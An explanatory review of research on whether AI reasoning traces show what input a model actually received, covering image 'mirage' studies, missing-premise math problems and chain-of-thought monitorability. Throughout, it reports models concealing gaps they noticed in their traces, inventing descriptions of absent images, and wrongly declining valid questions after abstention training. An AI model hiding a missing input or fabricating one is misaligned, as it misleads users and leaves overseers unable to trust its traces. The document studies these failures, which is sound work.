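# Reasoning traces as evidence of what context an AI model has access to

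## What the model is given and what its reasoning shows

A reasoning trace, often called a chain of thought in the literature, is the text that an AI model writes before it gives its answer. Developers read traces to find out why a model went wrong. One common cause is that the model never received something it needed, because an image failed to upload, a file was empty, or a search returned nothing. The model sometimes mentions the gap in its trace, but sometimes describes the missing thing as if it were there.

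Suppose a user attaches a bar chart of a company's regional sales and asks, "By how much did sales in the north rise from 2023 to 2024?" The upload fails without an error message, so the model receives only the question. It replies that sales rose by about 12 percent. Either of the following traces, both invented for illustration, could have preceded that reply.

> *Invented trace A.* The user is asking about a chart, but I can't see an image in the message. Regional sales often grow 10 to 15 percent in a good year. I'll say about 12 percent.

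> *Invented trace B.* Looking at the chart, the bar for the north is at about 50 million in 2023 and about 56 million in 2024. That is a rise of 12 percent.

The user sees only the reply, so they cannot tell the two cases apart. A developer who reads trace A learns at once that something went wrong with the chart, but one who reads trace B will probably conclude that the chart arrived and the model read it correctly.

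OpenAI ran almost exactly this test for its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and measured the share of responses that counted as deceptive. The rate was 0.87 for o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 0.09 for gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had trained on tasks with missing content and rewarded for admitting that it could not complete them. Both models are now old, but the gap between them suggests that training strongly affects how a model behaves when an input is missing.

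### How an application builds the context

The context is everything an application gives the model for one response. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, lists what the context includes: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), every message so far, the images, documents and tool results in those messages, and the descriptions of the tools the model may call.

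The model does not receive these as separate objects. It receives one sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a word or smaller. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library for running models, explains how an application's messages become that sequence. Each message has a role (user, assistant or system) and content. A template combines the list of messages into a single string and inserts control tokens that mark who is speaking and where each message starts and stops. Many templates then add a final marker that opens the assistant's response, because without it the model may continue the user's message. Hugging Face's *Multimodal processors* describes a similar process for images, in which the text contains a placeholder for each image and the software replaces it with the pattern of tokens that the particular model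 requires.

One template on Hugging Face's site, *chat template.jinja*, writes an image token for each item of type "image" in a user's message. If the chart failed to upload and the application left the item out, the template writes no image token. The model then receives exactly the same tokens as it would if the user had forgotten to attach the chart or never had one.

Placeholders in text behave similarly. Suppose the developer's prompt contains the words "Caption of the chart:" followed by a variable that does not exist. In Jinja, a common template language, an undefined variable prints as an empty string by default, according to its *Template Designer Documentation*, so the model gets a heading with nothing after it. Developers can configure Jinja to behave differently, but only if they think to do so.

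Tools, which are programs the model can ask the application to run, leave a little more in the model's context. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the reply to a tool call must include the call's identifier, but its content and error flag are both optional. A failed call to a weather service can therefore return a connection error with the flag set, so the model can tell the user what happened. A carelessly written wrapper around the same service can return only the identifier. The model then sees its own request and an empty reply, which is ambiguous because many tools return nothing when they succeed.

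Some systems mark missing context. The feature described in Anthropic's *Context editing* can clear old tool results when a long conversation passes a set threshold, and it replaces each one with placeholder text to show the model that something was removed. The software can add this text because it removed the results itself. But if an upload fails and no part of the application registers the failure, no placeholder marks the missing content.

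*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how much a label helps models notice missing text. Fu and colleagues gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, and asked which ones were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, averaged 66.9 on the F1 score, which penalizes both overlooked deletions and lines wrongly listed as deleted. When the researchers put the words "missing line" in angle brackets at each gap, its score rose to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2 to 62.1. Models found *inserted* lines far more easily, with scores near 99.5 on poems. Fu and colleagues hypothesize that deletions are harder to find because of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it computes the next one. A deleted line leaves no token to attend to. The placeholder result fits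 this hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

A failed upload differs from the *AbsenceBench* task in ways that could make the gap either easier or harder to notice. A missing chart should be easier to notice than a missing line of a long poem, because it is one large object that the user's question names. But a model with a failed upload has no original to compare against, as the models in *AbsenceBench* did. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI systems that check AI-written clinical notes, identifies a practical limit of the placeholder repair. It doesn't help a checker who doesn't already know where the gap is, and a checker who knows that already knows something is missing.

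The question mentions "the chart," which presupposes an image, but the input contains no image tokens. A model can tell that the chart is missing only by inferring it from this mismatch.

### Context and weights

If the model never received the chart, the 12 percent figure most likely came from its weights. Weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and they hold whatever the model learned, such as grammar, facts, and what a sales chart generally looks like. Anthropic describes the context as a "working memory", distinct from the data on which the model trained. The context is new for each response, while the weights stay the same from one user to the next.

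A trace doesn't label the source of each claim. A model could write "Sales in the north were about 50 million" whether it read the figure from an image or estimated it from what such figures tend to be. A correct answer doesn't show that the model had the image either, because if the chart came from a well-known annual report, the model might remember the figures. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that leading models readily describe images nobody supplied, and they note that such a response can be accurate and coherent throughout. They suspect that the model bases the imagined picture on what it already knows and expects.

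### Why a model writes a trace

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result to compute later tokens, which lets it work through problems that would not fit into a single step. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes current reasoning models as using their traces extensively for this kind of serial computation. Developers encourage this through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. OpenAI reports that its reasoning models learn in this way to try different strategies and recognize their own mistakes before they answer.

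Training shapes a reasoning trace to help produce an output that scores well. An observer who uses the trace to find out what the model received is using it for a different purpose. Nothing in training requires the model to note what inputs it has. The model may write "I can't see an image" because that affects what it does next, or it may give a number without mentioning that the image is missing.

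An application may display a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. The model may also lose access to its earlier traces. Anthropic's interface removes the reasoning of previous turns from the history on some older Claude models and on the smaller Haiku models, but keeps it by default on newer Opus and Sonnet models. Suppose the user follows up with "And if that continues, what about 2025?" If trace A has been removed, the context still includes the model's statement that sales rose by 12 percent, but not the reasoning that shows it made the number up.

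### Delivered, noticed, used

People who consult a trace about a missing input tend to conflate three questions: whether the input reached the model, whether the model detected that it was present or missing, and whether the answer depended on it.

A log of the application's request shows directly whether the model was given the chart. The model's reasoning trace is only indirect evidence. It is good evidence when the model repeats a detail it could hardly have guessed, such as an odd serial number printed in the corner of the chart, and poor evidence when the model repeats something that most sales charts contain.

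Reasoning traces are especially useful as evidence of what a model did with its context, including whether it noticed that something was missing. If the model writes "I can't see an image", that is about as direct a sign of noticing as an outsider can get without examining the model's internals. A trace that mentions neither an input nor its absence is much weaker evidence, because the model may have noticed a gap without writing it down. It may also have missed an input that it did receive, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the context grows.

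Whether the answer *depended* on the input is a question about what would have happened otherwise. The usual test is to ask the same question many times with the input and many times without it, and to compare the answers. Suppose the model says "12 percent" in 90 of 100 runs with the chart and in 30 of 100 runs without it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use a measure that fits this case. Write *p*₁ for the rate with the input and *p*₀ for the rate without it; then

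*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9 ≈ 0.67.

The chart influenced at least two thirds of the "12 percent" answers that the model gave when it had the chart. This assumes that having the chart doesn't make the model more likely to reach 12 percent without using it. The true share could be higher, since the chart may also have influenced answers the model would have reached anyway.

The calculation cannot identify which of the 90 responses depended on the chart, so Bürger and colleagues limit their claims to whole distributions of traces. This is awkward for debugging, where the developer usually wants to explain one bad response.

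The trace often cannot fill the gap, because an input can shape the answer without the trace showing that it mattered. On a hard medical-diagnosis task, Bürger and colleagues found that the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers for which the model needed its trace, yet the models almost never mentioned that influence. A model can also cite an input it never received as its main evidence, as Trace B shows.

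### Four cases and a false alarm

When an input is missing, the trace and the answer can combine in four ways. The table gives invented wording for each, based on the failed chart upload, and adds a fifth row for a chart that did arrive.

| Case | In the trace | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed gap | "There is no image here." | "I can't see a chart. Could you attach it again?" |
| Concealed gap | "There is no image here. I'll assume 12 percent." | "Sales rose by about 12 percent." |
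| Unmentioned gap | "They want year-on-year growth. About 12 percent." | "Sales rose by about 12 percent." |
| Imagined input | "The bar for 2024 is at 56 million." | "Sales rose by about 12 percent." |
| False alarm (the chart arrived) | "There is no image here." | "I can't see a chart. Could you attach it again?" |

If the model tells the user that it is missing some context, the only harm to the user is a delay. The model might also offer a guess, which is fine as long as it labels the guess.

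Reading the trace is most useful when the model conceals a gap in what it was given, because the trace contains what the answer leaves out. OpenAI suggests that a model might learn to do this from fallible graders, which can give a confident answer a high reward even when the model's own reasoning indicates uncertainty. Reinforcement learning then makes such answers more likely.

When a model doesn't mention that the chart is missing, its reasoning trace is almost useless as evidence of whether it was given the chart, because a model that had the chart might write the same few words.

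A reasoning trace that describes an input the model was never given is misleading, because it suggests the model had that input. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage when the input is an image and the model describes it without any sign of doubt. They report no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions in these traces and those that models write when they have a real image, and they conclude that inspecting traces alone cannot establish whether a model used an image.

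OpenAI's deception rate measures how often a user-facing response misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. A concealed gap fits this definition, but an imagined chart is harder to classify because an answer based on it agrees with the trace. A developer cannot tell from a single figure such as 0.87 which of the two happened. The difference matters because someone reading the traces would catch the concealed gaps but miss the imagined charts.

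A false alarm, in which the model says something is missing when nothing is, has the same wording in the table as a disclosed gap, so only the application's own record can separate them. Tests that remove every image cannot detect false alarms, so a model that claimed never to see any image would get a perfect score on the chart test. A developer who rewards models for admitting that something is missing therefore has reason to check that they do not start raising false alarms.

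*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes a trace's faithfulness from its monitorability. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a trace reports what actually produced the answer. *Monitorability* is how well an observer, whether a person or another model, can infer a stated property of the model's behavior from its trace. The chart example shows why the distinction matters. Trace B may well be partly faithful, since the model could have obtained 12 percent by comparing 50 with 56, as it wrote. But it is unfaithful about where those numbers came from, which is what an observer needs to know to tell whether the model received the chart. Trace A could misreport how the model settled on 12 rather than 11 or 14, and the same observer would still learn from it that the model had found no chart.

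## Experiments that remove an image

In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to leading models with no image attached. Their test, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including brain scans, license plates and floor plans. The models got no system prompt and no warning that the image was missing.

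GPT-5 then read each answer and judged whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The *mirage rate* is the percentage of answers that did neither. The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described absent images over 60 percent of the time on average. When the researchers asked which celestial object an image showed, Gemini 3 Pro described the south polar ice cap of Mars, GPT-4.1 the rings of Saturn, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the craters of the Moon.

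Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the newer models don't necessarily have lower mirage rates. Asadi and colleagues observed that the newest version of a model sometimes had a higher rate than older ones.

The researchers then added an instruction, of a kind developers often use in evaluations, that told the model to base its statements on the visual evidence in the data. Most models' mirage rates rose to between 90 and 100 percent. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply, even in the companies' consumer apps, where models had otherwise noticed missing images more often. An application could easily insert such a line by accident if it counts a user's attachments before the upload fails.

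GPT-5 judged only the answers, so a mirage rate doesn't show how often a trace would have revealed that the image was missing. An answer would count as a mirage whether the model concealed the missing image, didn't mention it, or imagined one. The rate is a good measure of how often a user gets no warning.

### Absent scans and invented diseases

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image that it had not been given: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They repeated each request with 200 random seeds, which vary the random choices a model makes as it writes. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases taken together were more common. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

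The prompt may have contributed to this bias. It contained a request for a "final diagnosis", which suggests that there is something to diagnose, and a false statement that one image was attached. The test therefore resembles an application registering an image and then losing it more than a user forgetting to attach one.

### Right answers without the image

A model can also answer a question about an image correctly without having the image. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, both with and without the images. They defined a model's *mirage score* on a benchmark as

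mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%.

For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9 percent) in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that covers 30 academic subjects, without the images. With the images it scored 76.0 percent, so its mirage score was 47.9 / 76.0, or about 63 percent. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without the images.

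Lucky guesses explain some of this. Asadi and colleagues describe the MMMU-Pro questions as having four options each, so a model that guessed blindly would get 25 percent right, for a mirage score of 33 percent (25 / 76.0). GPT-5.1's score of 63 percent is much higher, but it should be compared with 33 percent rather than zero. The baseline is higher still on yes/no questions.

The researchers also claim that, for every model and benchmark they tested, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that the images added, which means a mirage score above 50 percent. But their counts for Gemini 3 Pro give scores of about 49 percent on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, and 47 percent on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. The claim may come from different runs of the model, but as stated it seems slightly too strong.

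Asadi and colleagues proposed a procedure called B-Clean to test vision more fairly. It runs every model being compared without images, then discards each question that any of them answered correctly. With three models, this removed 75 percent of MMMU-Pro and 77 percent of MicroVQA. Luck matters here too, since three models guessing independently on four-option questions would remove about 58 percent of them.

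On the MicroVQA questions that remained, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent, below the 20 percent expected from random guessing among five options. The procedure keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so if the image doesn't change its answer, GPT-5.1 gets the question wrong again. The below-chance score therefore suggests that GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer with and without the image.

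### Guessing and assuming

In another test, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better in 23 when it wasn't told that the image was missing, and better in only 5 when it was told.

The researchers' explanation is that the two prompts make models answer in different ways. A model that knows it is guessing relies on obvious clues in the question and answers conservatively. A model that assumes an image is present describes a plausible one, drawing on associations from its training, including patterns in how benchmark writers phrase questions and choose answers. This explanation fits another of their results, in which Gemini 3 Pro, given no images, scored higher on two benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark.

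The experiment is inconclusive because the added text included a request to guess as well as a statement that the image was missing. The request might lead a model to put in less effort. Testing a prompt that combines the same statement with a request for careful reasoning would help to separate these effects.

If the explanation is right, a model could answer correctly more often when its trace describes an imaginary image than when it acknowledges that the image is missing. A developer who takes a correct answer as a sign that the model saw the image would then be misled most often by traces that describe an imaginary one.

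### Visual language from a model without vision

Asadi and colleagues tested how much one can infer from a trace that sounds visual. They took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small text-only language model with about 3 billion parameters, and trained it further on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays, with every X-ray removed.

On questions held back from training, it outscored all the leading multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. It also wrote explanations comparable to, and sometimes indistinguishable from, the benchmark's reference explanations. The original Qwen model was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test.

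This shows that detailed, correct and visual-sounding explanations can come from the wording of questions alone, but not that larger models produce theirs this way. The small model was trained on many questions from the same benchmark, and questions in ordinary use are less predictable.

The researchers noticed no difference between larger models' traces with and without an image, but they judged this by reading the traces themselves. Their methods section describes no blinded test in which people tried to sort the traces, so there may be subtle differences that nobody has looked for systematically. They also acknowledge that they did not identify the mechanism behind mirages and that they inferred their account of it from the models' behavior. *Mirage Probes* (2026) instead looks for signs of mirages in models' internal activations.

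### A study in which models refused

In *Seeing Is Solving*, Croteau and Heffernan found nearly the opposite behavior. They gave six models 376 middle-school math problems that can't be solved without a figure, and ran each problem three times with the figure and three times without it. The models refused to answer in 95 to 99 percent of the runs without the figure.

The choice of models doesn't explain the conflicting results. GPT-4.1, which described Saturn's rings without being given an image in the study by Asadi and colleagues, refused in 97.7 percent of runs here. OpenAI's o3, which did badly in the chart test, refused in 97.6 percent.

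A difference in the prompts probably matters more. Croteau and Heffernan asked for answers in a fixed format with an "isSolvable" field, and told the models to set it to false if information was missing and to list what they needed. Phantom-0 gave models no such option. Some of the math prompts may also have contained a clue that an image was missing, because the researchers report that they "anonymized" any HTML image tags in the problem text. If this left an empty tag in place, it would have worked like the placeholders that helped models find missing lines in *AbsenceBench*.

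*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of prompts more cleanly, by changing the instruction while keeping the model and questions the same. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, questions with a black image or the wrong image. It answered as if the image supported the question 45 percent of the time. An instruction to answer directly raised this to 90 percent, and an instruction to abstain when necessary lowered it to 7 percent. An effect this large could account for most of the gap between the two studies, though a small model may be more sensitive to instructions than a large one.

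Giving models the option to reject the other answers may not be enough to make them do so. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) blacked out the frames of videos, asked models what the videos showed, and included "None of the above" among the options. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly only 3 percent of the time. It still had the soundtrack and may have inferred the picture from the sound. The math prompt, by contrast, told models explicitly when to refuse.

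Whether a model asks for a missing figure also depends on the problem. One of the math problems asks for the perimeter of a wire picture frame bent around an 8-by-10-inch rectangle. The missing figure shows that the wire forms a row of semicircular bumps, which makes the answer 62.8 inches. Grok 4 asked for the figure, but o3 added up the sides of the rectangle in one of its runs and answered 36. The text contains everything needed for an ordinary perimeter problem, so nothing prompts a model to look for more. Most of the other problems clearly lack necessary information, such as a length that only the figure gives.

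*OneScene-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about photographs of one scene from several viewpoints, makes a more systematic comparison. With the images removed, Gemma-4-31B refused all 300 questions about whether views were consistent and 293 of 300 about spatial relations, but only 21 of 700 counting questions. Three other models refused none of the same 1,300 questions.

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found that models rarely abstained under ordinary prompts. When the models did abstain, it was usually because an image or passage was missing. If the evidence was present but degraded or contradictory, they tried to reconcile it with the question.

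A prompt that encourages refusals also produces false alarms. When Croteau and Heffernan supplied the figures, the models still called 7 to 32 percent of runs unsolvable. In some of those runs, the model may have refused because it could not read the figure, not because it thought the figure was missing. With the instruction to abstain, Ahmed and colleagues' model similarly failed to answer 38 percent of questions that came with the right image.

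These rates can be used to estimate how strongly a single response indicates whether the model received the figure. With the math prompt, GPT-4.1 refused in 97.7 percent of runs without the figure and 15.6 percent of runs with it, so a refusal was about six times as likely when the figure was missing. An answer was about 37 times as likely when the figure was present (84.4 percent against 2.3 percent), which made it strong evidence that the figure had arrived. Under the evaluation instruction that Asadi and colleagues used, a confident answer would be almost no evidence of this, because most models gave one nearly every time without an image. To interpret a response, a developer needs rates like these for their own model and prompt.

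### The wrong scan

A model sometimes receives the wrong image. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) simulated this in *Beyond Accuracy*. They took 100 medical questions from each of four benchmarks and asked each one with its real image, with a plain gray image, and with an image from a different question. They compared the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two versions further trained by reinforcement learning on medical questions, one with images and one with text only.

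For one question, "Is the liver normal?", the researchers replaced the abdominal CT scan with a chest X-ray. The version trained with images wrote that a chest X-ray is the wrong kind of scan for the liver and that it could not say whether the liver was normal. The version trained on text also noted that a chest X-ray does not show the liver in detail, but it still described a liver of normal size and shape and concluded that the liver was normal.

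This trace is partly good evidence. It correctly identifies the image as a chest X-ray, so a developer who read it would discover the mix-up at once. But the model's conclusion doesn't follow from that identification, and someone who saw only the answer would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Zafar and colleagues counted such disconnects, in which a model claimed to see something but gave the same answer with the wrong image. These made up 38 to 43 percent of all responses, and 53 to 61 percent of the responses that contained a visual claim. (Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a summary by the same researchers, gives the 38 to 43 percent figure as a percentage of visual claims, but the formula in the paper divides by all responses.)

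That overstates how often the models ignored the image. Many of the questions have only two possible answers, and the correct answer will often be the same for the wrong scan as for the right one, so even a model that examined every image carefully would give many identical answers. Comparing the two versions is more informative. The original model changed its answer 48 percent of the time when the image changed, and the version trained with images did so only 40 percent of the time, although it was slightly more accurate. With 400 questions in total, this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that rewarding correct answers can teach a model to rely less on the image.

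### What training rewards

In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for why models might learn to produce mirages. A model trains on examples that each contain an image *V*, a question *Q* and an answer *A*. Training lowers the model's loss, which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The argument compares the best possible model with the best one that ignores images.

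They call a model *grounded* to the extent that its answers change when one image replaces another. A *mirage solution* is a model with no grounding at all whose loss is nevertheless very close to the minimum. Their first proposition gives the exact price of ignoring the image:

loss of the best image-ignoring model − loss of the best model = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*).

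Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *H*(*A* | *Q*) is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) is the uncertainty given both the question and the image. The difference, *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*), is the information the image adds about the answer.

Suppose a training set contains many questions of the form "Did sales rise?", each with a chart that shows the answer. If the answer is "yes" half of the time, the chart provides one bit of information, and a model that ignores it incurs one bit of loss per question. But if companies mostly publish charts of rising sales, and the answer is "yes" 95 percent of the time, the chart provides only about 0.29 bits, so training does much less to make the model use it.

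The proposition shows that the loss barely penalizes ignoring the image when questions are predictable, but not that training produces a model that ignores it. To support that further step, Ahmed and colleagues point out that developers usually build these models on language models that already predict text very well, which gives the text an advantage from the start. Questions also vary a lot in how predictable they are. Across their ten subject areas, images raised accuracy by anywhere from 1 to 77 percentage points.

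The second proposition is about inputs that never occur in training. If every training question comes with the right image, how the model handles a missing or wrong image doesn't affect its loss, so training neither encourages nor discourages a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues then *suppose* that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question. Since people tend to collect medical images that show something notable, the imagined scans would tend to show disease, as Gemini 3 Pro's did.

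The first half of this proposition is hard to dispute, but it applies only if the training data contain no missing images, and OpenAI deliberately included tasks with missing content when it trained gpt-5-thinking. The second half is a hypothesis about what models do when training gives no guidance. The simplest version, in which the model imagines the single most likely image, fits poorly with the variety of diagnoses that Gemini 3 Pro gave across 200 seeds, and the averaging version fits better.

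### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. The first stage trains the part of the model that connects images to text, rewarding it for matching each question with its own image rather than with other images. The second shows the model each question four times: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same subject area, and a wrong image from another area. The model learns to answer in the first case and to decline in the other three.

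They applied this to ten open models, some with more than one seed, for 15 trained versions in all. On new questions with a black or wrong image, the original models answered as if the image were valid between 45 and 88 percent of the time. After training, this fell to between 3 and 18 percent. The judge that measured these rates tended to overcount mirages compared with human raters, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

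The most informative results come from experiments that varied the training examples for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows how often the model produced mirages for each kind of invalid image, and how often it wrongly declined to answer when it had the right image.

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same area | Wrong image, other area | Declined with right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
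| None (original model) | 0.724 | 0.372 | 0.246 | 0.016 |
| Right images only | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.000 |
| Right images and black images | 0.000 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.000 |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 0.912 | 0.720 | 0.688 | 0.004 |
| All four kinds of image | 0.000 | 0.170 | 0.014 | 0.222 |

Further training on ordinary examples made mirages almost universal, as one would expect if a model learns from such data that every question has an answer in the image. Training on black images eliminated mirages for black images but had no effect on mirages for wrong images. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions barely helped either. The model seems to learn to decline only for the kinds of bad input it was trained on, or similar kinds.

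These results support the second proposition more than the first. All the versions in the table skipped the first stage of the remedy, and the last one still did very well. When the researchers used the first stage alone on the same model, mirages rose from 45 to 73 percent. They also proved that a certain contrast between images would rule out mirage solutions, but the proof covers a different formula from the one they used in the first stage. When they trained with the formula from the proof, mirages stayed near their original level.

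The main drawback is false alarms. Across four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model declined 4 to 25 percent of questions that came with the right image, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most false alarms. One version of another model, InternVL3-8B, reached a mirage rate of 3 percent but declined 44 percent of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 53 to 36 percent.

The tests also don't cover failed uploads. A black image still gives the model image tokens, but a failed upload may give it none. Training on black images did not carry over to wrong images, so it may not carry over to missing ones either.

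## Experiments that remove a fact, a file or a tool

In most of the image experiments, researchers graded only the models' answers. Researchers who delete facts from written problems have also graded the reasoning traces. They find that models often mention in the trace that a fact is missing and then answer anyway.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled four sets of unsolvable math problems for *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. The simplest has 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(*a* + *b*). For the second, they swapped the questions between elementary word problems, so that a story about cookies might end by asking how many pencils someone has, and kept 300 of the results. For the third, they took problems from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school math, deleted one number from each, and kept the 582 that people could no longer solve. For the fourth, they removed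 a premise from each of 58 competition problems.

GPT-4o checked the last two paragraphs of each response to see whether the model *abstained*, meaning it pointed out that information was missing instead of giving an answer. GPT-4o also checked each paragraph of the trace for doubt about whether the answer depended on something unspecified. The table shows the percentage of traces with at least one such doubt and the percentage of responses that abstained.

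| Model | Formulas: doubt in trace | Formulas: abstained | GSM8K: doubt in trace | GSM8K: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 6.0 | 95.5 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 100 | 42.0 | 83.3 | 24.6 |
| s1.1-32B | 100 | 18.0 | 100 | 16.0 |

On the GSM8K problems, at least 79 percent of DeepSeek-R1's responses (95.5 − 16.5) must have expressed doubt in the trace but still given a definite answer. The doubt usually appeared early, in about the second paragraph.

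This measure of doubt is generous, because a single doubtful paragraph was enough to count and DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 54 paragraphs per incomplete problem. The published rates also cover only incomplete problems, so they don't show how often a model expresses the same doubts when nothing is missing. Word counts provide a partial check, since DeepSeek-R1 used words like "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per response when a number was missing and about 4 times when the problem was complete.

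Its responses also grew from 1,226 tokens on complete problems to 3,246 on incomplete ones. Responses from GPT-4o, which doesn't write a separate trace, stayed at about 200 tokens. A long, hesitant trace on an easy question is therefore a hint that something is missing, even if the answer sounds confident.

### From doubt to an answer

One DeepSeek-R1 trace shows how a model goes from detecting that a fact is missing to supplying one itself. The task is to find the original price of last year's best-selling book, given that Kyle bought it for $19.50.

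The model first considers whether "last year's" implies a discount. The problem doesn't mention one, and the model concludes that nobody could determine the original price without more information. It then considers making an assumption and suggests that the standard discount might be 25 percent "or something". It goes back and forth for about 30 more paragraphs, considering whether an earlier problem gave the discount, whether this is a trick question, and whether the $19.50 includes sales tax. It settles on $26 as the most plausible answer, while acknowledging that this rests on an assumption.

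In the answer that the user sees, the model calls a 25 percent discount "a common assumption" and calculates 19.50 / 0.75 = 26. This is *substitution*, in which a model uses a guess, a default or remembered material in place of the missing input. The user learns what the model assumed, but not that it had judged the problem impossible to solve. The answer also makes the assumption sound better founded than it was in the trace.

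Even a trace this open doesn't show where the 25 percent came from, because GSM8K is public and the model may have seen the original problem in training and remembered the deleted discount.

### Noticing a gap and asking about it

A model that notices missing information could ask the user for it. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tests how often models do this, using 1,311 incomplete math problems rewritten from complete ones. Some lack a premise, such as a question about a bicycle's speed that gives no information about how fast it travels. Others lack a goal and only state a fact, such as "A bicycle is traveling at 20 feet per minute."

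The researchers gave these problems to five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini. With no further instructions, the models asked for information on 19 to 34 percent of the problems with a missing premise. When instructed to ask questions if necessary, they did so on 44 to 56 percent of these problems. Even with that instruction, they asked for information on at most 8 percent of the complete problems.

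A question from one of these models is therefore strong evidence that something is missing, but an answer is almost no evidence that the problem was complete. Without the instruction, DeepSeek-R1 answered 79 percent of the problems with a missing premise in one set and over 99 percent of the complete ones. In the math problems with missing figures, by contrast, a prompt that told models when to refuse made an answer strong evidence that the model had received the figure.

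Huang and colleagues examined reasoning traces from cases in which the model failed to ask about a missing premise. They used only DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, because the other models didn't return their traces. In 74 to 81 percent of these traces, the model tried to work around the gap, for example by assuming a value. In 19 to 28 percent, it recognized that it needed to ask. In one of these, the model reasons that it might give a wrong answer if it doesn't ask, decides that it's best to request more details, and drafts the question. Its answer then solves the problem without asking the question, which conceals the gap the model had recognized.

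Huang and colleagues' 19 to 28 percent is far below the 83 to 100 percent that Fan and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Fan and colleagues counted any doubt about the problem, while Huang and colleagues counted only traces that recognized a need to ask, excluded the cases in which the model did ask, and graded only the first ten steps of longer traces. A model can suspect that a number is missing without considering that the user could supply it.

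Missing goals produced a different pattern, in which the model imagined a goal and pursued it in about 95 to 98 percent of the failures. The trace showed the model recognizing a need to ask in no more than 5 percent of them. These traces were about as long as those for complete problems, so a developer who looked for unusually long traces would miss them. A developer who compared the goal in the trace with the user's message would see the problem immediately.

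### Flaws that models raise only when asked

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models about 650 images, each with an instruction that doesn't fit what the image shows. Some instructions refer to an absent object, such as a frying pan when the stove is empty. Others are ambiguous, assume something the image contradicts, or ask for something impossible.

OpenAI's o3 pointed out the flaw in 31 percent of cases. When the researchers asked it directly, for example whether the object was present, it answered correctly 83 percent of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 35 and 65 percent. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models can spot these flaws but often don't unless prompted.

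The direct questions exaggerate this ability, because every question within a category has the same correct answer. In the "absent object" cases, for instance, the object is always absent, so a model that always answered "no" would get them all right. InternVL2.5-8B may have been answering "no" nearly every time, since it scored 92 percent on absent objects but only 3 percent on contradictions, where the correct answer is "yes". That can't explain o3's results, which were 96 percent on absent objects and 75 percent on contradictions.

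The researchers also asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering, and graded the two parts separately. GPT-4o's reasoning identified the flaw in 41 percent of cases, but its answers did so in 18 percent. The difference for o3 was about 15 percentage points. o3 produces its own trace separately from this requested reasoning, so the result doesn't directly show what that trace contained.

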